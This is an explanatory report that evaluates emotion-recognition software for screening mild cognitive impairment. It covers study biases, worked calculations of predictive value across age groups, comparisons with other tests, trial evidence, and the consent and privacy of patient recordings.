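Depressed patients might lower the software's specificity. In their earlier paper, Bergamasco and colleagues reported that the software cleared 92.7% of the healthy volunteers. Suppose that it would clear only 60% of depressed people whose thinking is normal, and that 30% of a clinic's unimpaired patients are depressed. It would then clear 0.7 × 92.7% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 83%, of all unimpaired patients. False alarms would rise from about 7 to 17 in every 100 unimpaired patients. The 60% and 30% are invented,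 but a vendor should be able to supply measured values.

Reported sensitivity is also too high when the impaired people in a study are more impaired than those the clinic will see. The earlier Turin sample included 9 people with dementia as well as 23 with MCI, yet the software detected only 61.9% of them, about 20 of the 32. The newer paper's results tables give only accuracy and F1 for MCI.

The best comparison group is people who came to the same clinic with the same worries and were found to be unimpaired. Brookshire's team used such a group, and its neural network could not distinguish them from people with Alzheimer's dementia.

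### Check 7: reuse and outside validation

Researchers who test many models on the same people will find one that does well by luck. If 20 models guess at random whether each of 54 people is impaired, each model has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The best of the 20 will typically score about 63%. Real models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows as a team tries more versions.

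Nested cross-validation protected the Turin team from this when they chose each classifier's settings, but not when they chose between classifiers. They tried three types on every comparison and reported the one with the best score on the test groups. For MCI, the three scored 76.0%, 68.4% and 66.7%. For Alzheimer's disease against other causes, which the team considers one of its most notable findings, they scored 75.4%, 64.3% and 58.6%. With 36 people, the interval around 75.4% runs from about 61% to 90%.

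The team had also used most of these people before. The earlier paper reported 76.7% for any impairment in 60 people, and the newer one added patients to that dataset and reported 73.6% in 64. Because the two groups are almost the same, the second result can't confirm the first, although the team takes it as a sign that the method held up in a more varied group. The researchers acknowledge that all participants were white and came from one centre, and they plan to test the system on independent groups.

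Speech researchers have reused data on a much larger scale. By 2024, 543 papers had cited the Pitt Corpus. Sun and colleagues report that three popular benchmarks, ADReSS, ADReSSo and ADReSS-M, consist of recordings from this corpus, so a vendor who has "validated on three datasets" may have tested the tool on many of the same people three times. Ng and colleagues count repeated use of one test set as a form of leakage, because developers gradually adjust their models to it. Leakage is also possible with large language models because, as *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026) warns, they may have originally been trained on these public recordings or transcripts.

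Results can change greatly when software is tested on data from a different source. In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained software on three of four datasets in English and Mandarin and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each dataset. A model that used the words people said had an average AUC of 0.769, but the four results ranged from 0.968 down to 0.520. For a clinic whose patients resembled those in the lowest-scoring dataset, the model would have been barely better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5.

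Lu's team also measured 70 features of speech and found that 59 were higher in patients in some datasets and lower in others. Patients' recordings contained more silence than healthy people's in three datasets and less in the fourth. Patients used a higher share of pronouns in every dataset, so some differences are consistent. Nobody has done a comparable test for facial emotion, where some studies have found more expression in impaired people and others less.

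### Questions for a vendor

A clinic can send these questions before it agrees to a demonstration, and ask for numbers of people, because a count of clips or frames can make 50 participants look like thousands.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| How many impaired people did the tool flag, and how many unimpaired people did it clear? | Four counts, at the cut-off the clinic will use, with confidence intervals |
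| How accurate is a model that knows only age, sex and education? | A figure for the same people, and the gain from adding the tool |
| Did anyone contribute recordings to both the training and the test data? | No, with a description of how the developers checked |
| Did you record patients and healthy people in the same rooms, with the same equipment, over the same period? | Yes, with dates and sites |
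| What does the software score on silence, or on video with the face blanked out? | Close to guessing |
| Who decided which participants were impaired? | Specialists who made a full diagnosis without seeing the tool's output |
| Where did the unimpaired participants come from? | The same clinics as the impaired ones, including people with depression or Parkinson's disease |
| How many versions did you try, and on whom? | A final version and cut-off, fixed before the test began |
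| Who has tested the finished tool elsewhere? | A separate team, at a site that supplied no training data, with results for each site |
| How many people could the tool not score? | A number, and the accuracy when each failure counts as an error |

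## What a positive result means for a patient

The chance that a patient with a positive result has mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is called the positive predictive value. It depends on how common MCI is among the people the clinic tests, as well as on the tool. Researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity from people whose diagnosis they already know, so even sound figures for these are not enough to work out a patient's chance of having MCI.

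### Testing 1,000 people in their early seventies

About 10% of people aged 70 to 74 have MCI, according to *Practice guideline update summary* (2018), a review for the American Academy of Neurology. Suppose a health service tests 1,000 of them with a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 76%. The Turin team reported 76.0% accuracy for telling people with MCI from healthy volunteers but did not publish sensitivity and specificity separately, so this example uses 76% for both.

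| | Tool flags | Tool clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| No MCI | 216 | 684 | 900 |
| Total | 292 | 708 | 1,000 |

Of the 292 people flagged, 76 have MCI, so the positive predictive value is 26%. A positive result raises a 72-year-old woman's chance of having MCI from 10% to 26%, so she probably doesn't have it. A negative result lowers her chance to 3.4%, because 24 of the 708 people cleared have MCI.

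At the two ends of the Turin figure's confidence interval, 65% and 87%, the positive predictive value would be 17% and 43%.

At the rates seen among under-75s in the Hisayama surveys, even among the 76 patients with correct positive results, 39 would have normal cognition again five years later and only 11 would have dementia. In the UK National Screening Committee's *Recommendation against national dementia screening*, the committee's director of programmes, Anne Mackie, similarly objected that many of the people with MCI identified by the questionnaires then in use would never develop dementia.

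### Age and setting

The table applies the same tool to the academy's prevalence figures for other ages and to a memory clinic where half the patients have MCI.

| People tested | Share with MCI | Positive predictive value | Chance of MCI after a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 to 64 | 6.7% | 19% | 2% |
| Aged 65 to 69 | 8.4% | 23% | 3% |
| Aged 70 to 74 | 10.1% | 26% | 3% |
| Aged 75 to 79 | 14.8% | 35% | 5% |
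| Aged 80 to 84 | 25.2% | 52% | 10% |
| Memory clinic | 50% | 76% | 24% |

A vendor who tested the tool in the memory clinic could truthfully advertise that three out of four positive results are correct, but only one in four would be correct if a health service then used it on people in their early seventies.

The prevalence figures are uncertain too. The academy has since retired the guideline, and the USPSTF notes that estimates for people aged 65 or over range from 3% to 42%, partly because researchers define MCI differently. The positive predictive value would be 9% at the lowest estimate and 70% at the highest. A clinic can get a better figure by counting how many of its own patients have been diagnosed with MCI by a specialist.

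The 76% positive predictive value for the memory clinic is probably too high, because it assumes that unimpaired patients there test negative as often as the Turin volunteers did. If only 60% of the unimpaired patients tested negative, because some are depressed, the value would drop to 66%.

Someone who mentions forgetfulness to a family doctor falls between these settings, often closer to the general population than to the memory clinic. The USPSTF cites studies in which 50% to 75% of adults had at least minor concerns about their memory, so a concern alone is weak evidence of impairment.

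### Following up with a MoCA

With three false alarms for every correct result, no service could send everyone it flagged to a specialist. A MoCA is a cheap second step. Suppose that it flags 80% of people with MCI and clears 80% of the others, which are invented figures, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Among the 1,000 people in their early seventies:

1. The software flags 76 people with MCI and 216 without.
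2. The MoCA flags 61 of the 76 and wrongly clears 15.
3. It clears 173 of the 216 and wrongly flags 43.

Of the 104 people with two positive results, 61 (59%) have MCI. Requiring a second positive result cuts false alarms from 216 with the software alone to 43, but raises missed cases from 24 to 39 among the 100 people with MCI.

Giving everyone a MoCA without the software would find 80 people with MCI and produce 180 false alarms. Using the software saves staff 708 MoCAs, or 118 to 142 hours at 10 to 12 minutes each, but misses 19 people with MCI whom those MoCAs would have found. A short-staffed service might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it should make the decision knowingly.

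The assumption that the two tests make unrelated mistakes is optimistic, because anxiety, depression and poor hearing can all interfere with both a MoCA and a recording of the face. If the MoCA wrongly flagged 40% of the software's false alarms instead of 20%, 86 of them would remain and the positive predictive value would be 41%. Related mistakes would help a little among people with MCI, because those the software flags would also be more likely to fail the MoCA, and the second step would miss fewer than 15 of them. The problem is worst when developers train the software on MoCA scores, as Jiang's and Fei's teams did, because a MoCA given afterwards will tend to repeat the software's mistakes.

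The MoCA cut-off also matters. If the test cleared only half of unimpaired people, as it probably would have in Turin with a cut-off of 25, 108 false alarms would remain and the positive predictive value would be 36%.

### Other tests

Emotion recognition has to compete with tests that clinics can already use or soon will. Pen-and-paper tests are the cheapest, but even the MMSE, which is fairly accurate for dementia, gives many false positives where dementia is uncommon. The USPSTF puts dementia at 3.2% of people aged 65 to 74, 9.9% of those aged 75 to 84 and 29.3% of those aged 85 or over. At those rates, fewer than one in four positive MMSE results would be correct in the youngest group, about half in the middle group and nearly four in five in the oldest. The UK National Screening Committee's 2019 review similarly found that most people under 85 with a positive result would not have dementia.

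Digital cognitive tests also save staff time, and they measure thinking directly. *Tablet-based augmented reality test spots mild cognitive impairment in under 15 minutes* (2026) describes a test that older people take by themselves. It combines movement, speech and augmented reality tasks, in which the tablet shows virtual objects in the room. The test identified MCI with an AUC of 0.90 among 638 people in three countries, and it did about as well in an independent validation. Very few emotion studies have attempted independent validation.

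A test with an AUC of 0.90 can have a sensitivity and specificity of about 82% each, if the scores of impaired and unimpaired people follow bell curves of the same width. The table compares this test with the others on the same 1,000 people.

| Test | People with MCI found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-based tool | 76 | 216 | 26% |
| MoCA (assumed accuracy) | 80 | 180 | 31% |
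| Emotion-based tool, then MoCA | 61 | 43 | 59% |
| Tablet test | 82 | 162 | 34% |
| Headband and tablet system from the 2026 wearable study | 84 | 166 | 34% |

The single tests perform similarly, and the studies behind them differ in quality, so the table does not rank them reliably. In the table, even a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is excellent for this field, gives two false positives for every true positive when one person in ten is impaired, so none of these tests is enough on its own for a diagnosis.

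In *MemScreen*, Dumurgier, Paquet and colleagues (2025) tested a smartphone app that people use unsupervised. It detected MCI better than the MMSE and better than part A of the Trail Making Test, in which people connect numbered circles in order as fast as they can. The MMSE is easy to outperform at detecting MCI, but the team included people from the general population, so the study is closer to screening than one limited to memory-clinic patients would be.

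Blood tests detect signs of amyloid or tau, not cognitive impairment itself. These proteins can begin to build up 20 years before symptoms, so a person with normal thinking can test positive. Someone whose MCI comes from damaged blood vessels or depression can test negative. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared such tests for people with symptoms. It cleared Lumipulse in May 2025 for specialists assessing people aged 55 or over, and a tau test later that year for primary care. Neither clearance covers the 1,000 people in the example, who have not reported symptoms.

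In March 2026, the Alzheimer's Association and two allied organisations wrote to members of Congress in support of a bill that would allow Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to cover blood-based screening tests for dementia (National Consumers League, 2026). They warned that without the bill, coverage could take many years even after a test's approval.

A blood test is most useful after a low MoCA score, when the patient is impaired and the doctor wants to know why. Emotion recognition is of little use at that stage, because the Turin team's result on causes came from only 36 people and the Emory team's classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class.

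### What an emotion-based tool would add

An emotion-based tool would rarely change what happens next in a memory clinic, because everyone there is due a full assessment. Cancelling that assessment after a negative result would be dangerous, since 24% of people who test negative have mild cognitive impairment (MCI). The tool could only be useful earlier, for deciding who gets a paper test.

Free information, such as age, can help a service choose whom to test further. MCI is two and a half times as common at ages 80 to 84 as in the early seventies, so a service could invite only the older group for a MoCA. A questionnaire that patients fill in at home also costs almost nothing. To be worth using, an emotion-based tool has to find more impaired people than these methods do for the same number of follow-up tests, and no published study has made that comparison.

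The most distinctive advantage of emotion recognition screening is that staff can repeat it often without bothering anyone, since a camera can watch a resident's face every day. But repeated testing produces more false alarms. Suppose a care home runs the tool once a month on people without mild cognitive impairment, and it wrongly flags 24% of them each time. If the errors are unrelated from month to month, 96% of these people will get at least one false alarm within a year. If the errors come from something permanent, such as a stiff face, the same 24% will get a false alarm every month, and repeating the test will never correct the mistake. Real errors would be a mixture of both kinds.

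Comparing each person with their own earlier recordings might avoid some false positives, because a naturally solemn man would be judged against his own usual expression. Developers would need to show that a change in expression predicts a change in cognition, which takes years of follow-up. A new prescription, a bereavement or a broken hearing aid could also change a person's expression.

### Whether screening helps patients

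Finding MCI earlier only helps people if it leads to better outcomes, so a more accurate test would not be enough to justify screening. The USPSTF found only one trial that tested whether screening improves outcomes. In that trial, IU-CHOICE, researchers randomly assigned 4,005 older people to be screened for cognitive impairment or not. Screening made no difference to quality of life after one, six or twelve months, or to the use of health care and planning for future care after twelve months.

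The trial is weaker evidence against screening than those results suggest. Of the people who screened positive, 66% refused a diagnostic assessment, so most never reached the point where treatment or planning could help. Quality-of-life data were also missing for 42% of participants at twelve months.

Refusals matter for any screening tool, even one that needs no effort from the patient. If 66% of the 292 people flagged in the example refused follow-up, only 26 of the 100 people with MCI would get an assessment. About 143 people without MCI would also refuse, and would never learn that their positive result was wrong.

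Treatment for mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is limited. In four trials with 1,919 participants, the older dementia drugs donepezil and memantine did not improve cognition in people with MCI. It is unknown whether the newer drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, benefit people found by screening.

#### Trials that measured diagnoses

More recent trials have measured how many people get a diagnosis, which is easier to change than their health. *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and Owora, 2025) reports on a trial of a patient questionnaire combined with software that looks for signs of dementia in medical records. The researchers randomly assigned nine clinics with 5,325 patients (HealthDay, *AI-Driven Method IDs Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias in Primary Care*, 2025). According to the Indiana University School of Medicine (2025), the combination increased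 detection and led to 41% more follow-up assessments, such as brain scans and cognitive tests, without taking any of the doctors' time.

This competes directly with an emotion-based tool because it is also cheap and effortless for staff, and a randomised trial supports it. The trial included only nine clinics, so some of the 41% increase in assessments may reflect differences between them. The increase is good only if the additional assessments benefited patients.

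The trial of 5-Cog, a short test designed not to depend on literacy or culture, has the same limitation. *Non-literacy biased, culturally fair cognitive detection tool in primary care patients* defines the main outcome as a doctor diagnosing MCI or dementia, ordering tests, prescribing a dementia drug or making a referral within 90 days. The researchers counted an order from the date the doctor made it, even if it was never carried out. All the patients had cognitive concerns, so this was a case-finding trial.

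Routine check-ups may also lead to earlier diagnoses. Medicare added detecting cognitive impairment to its annual wellness visit in 2011, and the Sealy Center on Aging's *Annual wellness visits, cognitive function, and early dementia diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which people who had the visit were more likely to have mild cognitive impairment identified sooner. But people choose whether to attend, and those who do may already be quicker to report a problem.

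#### Official positions

The USPSTF's 2020 conclusion that the evidence on cognitive screening is insufficient still stands. The panel met on 19 and 20 November 2026, its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) does not list cognitive screening among the topics. Most US insurers must cover any service that the panel grades A or B, so its decision on screening has financial consequences.

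The update is unlikely to help emotion-based tools. The USPSTF research plan limits the review to brief tests that are meant to measure cognition and that primary care staff can give. It excludes blood tests, studies that recruited from memory or neurology clinics, and accuracy studies that compared known patients with healthy people. The last two exclusions would rule out the Turin study and most of the others on emotion.

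The UK National Screening Committee accepted its staff's advice against population screening on 27 November 2025. Its reasons, recorded in *UK NSC draft minutes November 2025*, were that most available tools are still questionnaires with little value for screening a population, and that lecanemab and donanemab will not be available nationally because their benefits are limited. Members were concerned that a programme would do more harm than good.

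Some respondents to the committee's consultation wanted narrower screening. An old-age psychiatrist suggested testing older patients in acute hospitals and rehabilitation, and a geriatrician suggested testing people after an episode of delirium, which raises the risk of dementia. Cognitive impairment is common in these groups, so a positive result would be more likely to be correct. But emotion recognition would be hard to use with these patients, because illness, pain and sedatives all change facial expressions.

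### Harm from a false alarm

The 216 people with a false alarm will at least have to wait for and take another test. Salmon, Malkina and colleagues (2025) developed a 40-minute testing session in San Diego for patients whose doctor suspects a problem but isn't sure (*Effectiveness and utilization of a cognitive screening program for primary geriatric care*). Giving it to all 216 would take 144 hours, and patients with symptoms would wait longer as a result.

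Researchers know little about how a false positive affects people, and the USPSTF calls the evidence limited. Some studies found more stress and depression in people who knew they had been diagnosed with cognitive impairment, while others found no such link. IU-CHOICE found no difference in anxiety or depression between the screened and unscreened groups. This is reassuring, but a group average can hide harm to the few who test positive. If one person in ten tested positive and their anxiety rose by 3 points on a 21-point scale, the group's average would rise by only 0.3 points.

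The label can also do practical harm. The task force's research plan lists effects on insurance, driving and independence among the possible harms. An employer who learns that a 66-year-old bus driver has tested positive may take him off the road for months while he waits for an assessment that shows nothing wrong, and by then he may have retired. Families can take over someone's finances on similarly weak evidence.

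In the 5-Cog trial, doctors who had the test results recorded vague terms such as "cognitive deficit" or "memory loss" for 6.7% of patients, compared with 3.7% in the control group. These terms don't identify what is wrong, and they remain in the medical record, perhaps for longer than a clear label would. Some patients may also receive donepezil or similar drugs they don't need, which can slow the heart and cause fainting and falls.

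### Harm from false reassurance

For someone in their early seventies with no symptoms, being among the 24 people missed makes little immediate difference, because nobody would have tested them without the tool. A missed case becomes harmful when people dismiss a reason for concern because of the negative result. For example, a daughter who has noticed her father missing appointments may stop pressing him to see a doctor, and the doctor may be slower to investigate.

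The delay could mean he misses treatment for a reversible cause, such as a thyroid problem or a drug side effect. He could also make bad financial decisions or take his medicines wrongly before anyone steps in. Where lecanemab and donanemab are available, his disease might progress past the early stage at which they work. This last risk is smaller in the UK, where the health service does not provide these drugs nationally. A negative result should never be a reason to cancel an assessment prompted by a symptom.

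### Who bears more of the errors

The averages above don't show how much the accuracy of a result varies with age. Younger people get more false alarms for each correct positive, since four out of five positive results at 60 to 64 would be wrong. Older people are more likely to be falsely reassured, and at 80 to 84 one in ten of those who test negative would have MCI.

People with Parkinson's disease could have far more false alarms or far more missed cases, depending on what the tool looks for. Suppose that 30 of 100 such patients have MCI, and that 70% of both the impaired and the unimpaired have a still face. If the tool flags every still face and is as accurate as before on everybody else, it will flag 28 of the 30 people with MCI and 54 of the 70 without it. A positive result would raise a patient's chance of MCI only from 30% to 34%, and an unimpaired patient would have a 77% chance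 of a false alarm, more than three times the usual 24%.

A tool that flags negative expressions would instead miss people with MCI. If it cleared every patient with a still face, it would find only 7 of the 30 and falsely reassure the other 23. Both calculations are worst cases because they assume that a still face decides the result. They are also the reason to exclude people with Parkinson's disease from screening with such a tool until its developer has tested it on them.

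Depressed people are at risk of false alarms with both kinds of tool. Suppose 100 of the 900 people without MCI are depressed, and the tool wrongly flags 40 of them. For the total number of false alarms to remain 216, it would have to flag 22% of the others, so a depressed person would be almost twice as likely to get a false alarm. A doctor who then finds and treats the depression has helped the patient, but a depression questionnaire would have detected it sooner, without suggesting dementia to someone already low.

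Some trials follow a positive screen with a broader assessment. *Patient acceptability of brain health screening in primary care* (Greenwood-Hickman, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the eRADAR trial, in which software uses medical records to identify people at high risk of undiagnosed dementia. Clinics then invite them to a visit that covers cognition, depressive symptoms and independence in daily life, and encourage them to bring a relative or friend. Such a visit can find reasons for a positive result that a second reading from the same camera can't.

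People with learning disabilities are at risk of both missed and mistaken diagnoses of dementia, even with existing tests. The Down's Syndrome Association told the UK committee that doctors often attribute early signs of dementia to Down's syndrome, and at other times assume that any change is dementia when the cause is bereavement, depression or an infection. It called the MMSE inaccessible and inappropriate for people with a learning disability. A camera test that requires no reading or arithmetic might suit them better, but a developer would have to test it on them separately, because their faces and ways of showing emotion may differ from those in its training data.

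## Consent, disclosure and control of recordings

Software that screens patients without giving them a task can also run without their knowledge. It can score a patient's face during an ordinary video visit, or their voice during a phone call about a repeat prescription. Patients taking a MoCA, by contrast, know they are being tested and can refuse to answer.

### Screening during ordinary care

Researchers have screened patients during routine appointments, with their consent. In *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025) recorded 787 patients' visits to their doctors in New York and trained software to predict each patient's MoCA result from the sound of the conversation. Among 179 patients in Chicago, the software flagged 68.2% of the impaired people and cleared 63.6% of the others. The software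 did not use emotion labels, but a similar project, described in *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia*, records home nurses' visits and extracts emotional features from the speech.

The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record conversations. A clinic that already records visits for note-taking might need only a software update to start scoring the recordings for cognitive impairment, and patients who agreed to the note-taking might never find out.

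The setting also affects consent. Simon, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer’s?*, imagine a smart speaker that listens for signs of cognitive decline in a 77-year-old woman's home. In a clinic, she would know that a doctor was assessing her and could object. At home, she would probably consent by clicking on a long agreement that she hadn't read and that the company could later change.

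Wurtz, Manchester and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a tool for cognitive impairment screening*, asked 31 primary care patients in New York about software that would listen to their appointments for signs of impairment. The patients named more benefits than harms, and some trusted a computer to be less prejudiced than a doctor. But most wanted to be told about the screening at the start of the visit, and many wanted to be able to refuse. A 77-year-old woman said she might accept it with notice but would feel "ambushed" without it. The tool was hypothetical, and several patients thought it would be more accurate than a doctor, so they might be less approving if they were told about false alarms.

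### Capacity to consent

Consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it and decides freely. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, divide the capacity to do this into four abilities. They write about research, but clinicians assess the same four for treatment. For an emotion-based screening tool, a clinician could check them like this:

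| Ability | What the person should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Explain that software will use their face or voice to look for signs of memory or thinking problems |
| Appreciation | Recognise that the result could be about them, and could be wrong |
| Reasoning | Weigh the chance of earlier help against worry and further tests |
| Choice | Give the same answer when the clinician asks again a few minutes later |

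Capacity to consent depends on the decision, so someone may be able to agree to a single ten-minute recording but not to a year of filming by a company that keeps the data. Largent and colleagues warn that neither a diagnosis of MCI nor an MMSE or MoCA score shows that a person lacks capacity, although either can be a reason to check.

Most people with MCI can probably decide whether to consent to recording if it is explained clearly. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, interviewed 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease, whose symptoms ranged from MCI to mild dementia, and 30 healthy people about a hypothetical treatment. The patients scored slightly lower on understanding (5.1 out of 6, against 5.5), and the groups did not differ significantly on the other three abilities. Pictures and diagrams did not help significantly,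 but only 15 patients received them, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also excluded people with depression. An earlier study that Vossberg and colleagues cite did find impaired capacity in people with MCI, so a clinician should check each person's understanding.

In their Emory study, Jiang and colleagues required anyone signing the consent form to first restate the study's main goal, its risks and benefits, and what participants would have to do. For people with dementia, the team obtained consent from both the participant and a representative, although it acknowledged that some of these participants were competent to decide alone.

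A clinic could adopt the restatement unchanged, since it takes a few minutes and exposes misunderstandings. Dual consent is harder to justify outside research. It protects a person who has misunderstood, but it lets a relative veto a competent adult's choice and excludes people who have nobody to sign. When a patient has capacity but finds the decision difficult, Largent and colleagues recommend inviting a trusted person to take notes or help weigh the options, while the patient still makes the decision.

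### Representatives and the person's own assent

If a person lacks capacity for this decision, a representative decides, preferably by working out what the person would have chosen. *Research Advance Directives* cites a systematic review in which representatives mispredicted patients' treatment preferences in a third of cases, and another study in which 62.5% of representatives' judgements reflected their own wishes.

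The person's own reaction therefore still counts. Assent is a positive sign of agreement, in words or otherwise, and dissent is an objection, for which the person need not give a reason. Largent and colleagues advise researchers to respect a sustained objection in nearly all cases, even if the representative has consented. The researchers in *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, a Swedish study of how carers help people with dementia to move, sought assent close to the time of each video recording. They left out anyone whose wishes were unclear or who seemed distressed.

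Objections can be easy to misread. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* describes a person with dementia who kept unplugging the device. The carer thought the person did not recognise it or feared a fire, but the researchers point out that the person may have wanted to stop using it. Emotion recognition software may also score an objection as a symptom. A resident who refuses the test by scowling at the camera or turning away could get a higher impairment score.

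A clinic should rarely need a representative's consent for screening. Someone who cannot decide about a short recording, even with help, already has a good reason for a full assessment and would gain little from a screening test. Representatives matter more in care homes, where a camera may run for months and residents may lose the capacity to consent during that time.

Simon and colleagues describe a paradox in which valid consent has to come before cognitive decline, but the decline may already have begun. Largent and colleagues suggest watching for changes in how a participant copes with a long study, and reassessing their capacity to consent if changes appear. The first consent form can also name the person who should make decisions for the participant later. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* cites research showing that older adults find it hard to imagine being monitored.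 A care home could therefore run a trial week and ask residents for consent again at the end.

### Learning the result

Little is known about how people react when software tells them that they may have MCI. The closest evidence comes from people with normal cognition who learned their risk of Alzheimer's disease from a blood test, gene test or brain scan. *Informing Alzheimer's Biomarker Communication* reports that their distress has consistently been small and temporary. At a brain health clinic in Monza, Italy, people with a positive blood test for tau had a median score of 11.5 on a distress scale on which 33 suggests post-traumatic stress disorder (*Dementia risk factors and biomarkers in subjective cognitive decline*). *Long-Term Recall of Amyloid PET Results* notes that evidence on the long-term effects is limited.

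These findings are reassuring for clinics that disclose results in the same way. The Monza team followed a disclosure protocol, and its patients had come to a brain health clinic. Someone who receives an unexpected alert after a video call about a sore knee has had no such preparation. Averages can also hide severe reactions. In one trial described in the first of these papers, one in five participants said they would consider physician-assisted death if they became impaired and were suffering or a burden to others. A clinician, not an app, should therefore give the result in person and ask about mood.

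Some people would rather not know whether they have cognitive impairment. One patient in Wurtz's study, a woman of 66, said she would worry about dementia every time she forgot a word. Another, a single father with a 10-year-old daughter, wanted to know everything about his health. Both positions are reasonable. Knowing allows people to plan, and an assessment may find a treatable cause. But people cannot unlearn a result, and many positive results would be wrong.

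A clinic can respect a patient's wish not to know their screening result only if it asks before running the analysis. Once a score exists, the doctor has to decide whether to act on it, and a relative or another clinic may find it in the record.

### Attitudes to passive monitoring

Surveys suggest that many older people would accept some monitoring, but few researchers have asked about software that analyses faces. In *Technology Use and Monitoring Preferences in Older Adults* (Lawrence, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), 86% of 171 respondents were open to software tracking their mobility and 77% to software tracking their typing speed and errors, but only 62% would let it count their calls. Their average age was 56, so many were younger than the people a dementia screening programme would test.

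Hackett, Wurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Views of Smartphone-Based Monitoring for Dementia Risk*, interviewed 17 people with an average age of 77. Thirteen said they were likely to join a study that monitored their phones, but all 17 came from an Alzheimer's research centre, so they were probably more favourable to research than most people. Some worried about data breaches or doubted that the measurements would be clinically useful.

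How people feel about being recorded also depends on what the recording shows. In *I had eyes on me to help me*, many older people with MCI who had a monitoring device at home worried at first that it would show them undressed, and felt better once they learned that it showed only silhouettes. An emotion-based tool needs an image of the face, so it cannot offer that reassurance while it is recording.

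*Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, a systematic review, found that older people worried less about privacy than carers and researchers did, and would give up some privacy for safety and the chance to stay at home. It also found that preferences vary too much to generalise.

People who are unconcerned about privacy may not understand the risks. In *Digital data privacy concerns of cognitively normal and impaired older adults*, Mis, Lester‐Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people who had joined a monitoring study. The 19 with cognitive impairment were less concerned about privacy in general than the others. A short presentation on how the study protected data reduced concern in both groups, but participants did not rate their own knowledge of how to protect their privacy significantly higher afterwards. Staff who give such a presentation should therefore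 check what people have understood, as the Emory team did.

### What can happen to a recording

The most immediate risk is that the vendor will use the recording to train its software. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in the United States. The plaintiffs allege that a note-taking tool sent conversations to its vendor, which used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not obtain proper consent from parents. The hospital strongly disputes this. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on another class action, in which the plaintiffs claim that recording patients with AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

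Patients may also have no right to hear the recordings the software analyzed. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington State treated exam-room audio like a doctor's handwritten notes. A patient there who wants to challenge a score may not be able to get the recording it was based on unless the clinic has promised access.

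Other people could use the score itself. Wurtz's patients often said they feared insurers would refuse them cover. In Simon's scenario, the woman's daughter gets alerts about her mother's speech, and a false alert could block her mother's bank transfers. The recordings could also become evidence in a court case about whether the woman may manage her own affairs. An employer could harm staff in similar ways with scores from a health check. These are foreseeable risks rather than reported cases, and data protection law restricts some of them, but a recording cannot cause any of them if nobody keeps it.

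A recording may also capture the wrong person. Simon and colleagues point out that a device could pick up a roommate's decline and attribute it to the device's owner. In a care home lounge, a camera would film visitors and staff who had not consented to being recorded.

### Anonymising faces and voices

Few people could trace a blood result once the name is removed, but a video still shows the person's face, and a speaker's neighbours would recognise her voice in a recording. She may also mention her address or her children's names. Blurring the face or distorting the voice would protect the person, but would also remove much of what the software needs to measure.

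Developers therefore often share derived features, such as the intensity of each facial movement, and keep the video private. This reduces the privacy risk by an amount that depends on the features. An average smile intensity reveals almost nothing about who smiled, but a long list of numbers from a face-analysis network may retain enough detail to match two recordings of the same person.

The terms of use for MECO, the Chinese dataset of older people watching films, differ between its paper and its website. In the paper, Chen and colleagues say that they strictly guarantee anonymity and release the dataset under an open licence (CC BY 4.0) that permits commercial reuse. On the website, they say that they will not release the raw recordings, in line with the participants' consent. They offer only derived features, for academic research, and forbid users to pass these on without permission.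 A company that read only the paper could conclude that it may build a product on the data. A buyer whose vendor used MECO should ask which terms the vendor accepted and whether the participants' consent covered commercial use.

The access controls are also weaker than they look. Anyone can download the encrypted files from a public link, and the team emails the password to researchers who apply. If one of them leaks the password, it will open every downloaded copy, and the team cannot recall those copies. The features described in the paper include 512 numbers per video frame from a face-analysis network. Someone with a video of a participant could run the same network on it and look for a match. A match would show whether that person was in the MCI group, because the supplement by Chen and colleagues lists each numbered participant's group. Whether such matching would work is untested.

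The *SILVER-Pain Dataset* is more cautious. It publishes part of its data openly, but anyone who wants the thermal and depth videos, the questionnaire answers or even the facial action units has to sign an agreement first.

### Safeguards

A clinic can put the following conditions in its contract with the vendor and its consent form.

| Risk | Safeguard | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Software scores visits or calls without notice | No background analysis. Staff start each test in front of the patient, and a light or message shows that it is running | Make a test call without starting the tool, and repeat after every update |
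| Patients agree to screening without realising it | Separate opt-ins for note-taking, screening and training, with no effect on care if they refuse | Read the form for boxes that the vendor has already ticked |
| An insurer, employer, bank or relative gets the score | One named use and a list of named recipients. Any new use needs new consent | Ask the vendor who has access, including its subcontractors |
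| Someone analyses old recordings with newer software | A deletion date that covers backups and the vendor's copies | Ask for written confirmation after the first deletion |
| A leaked video identifies the patient | Software extracts the features on the clinic's own device, and only the features leave it | Ask whether the features could match two recordings of one person |
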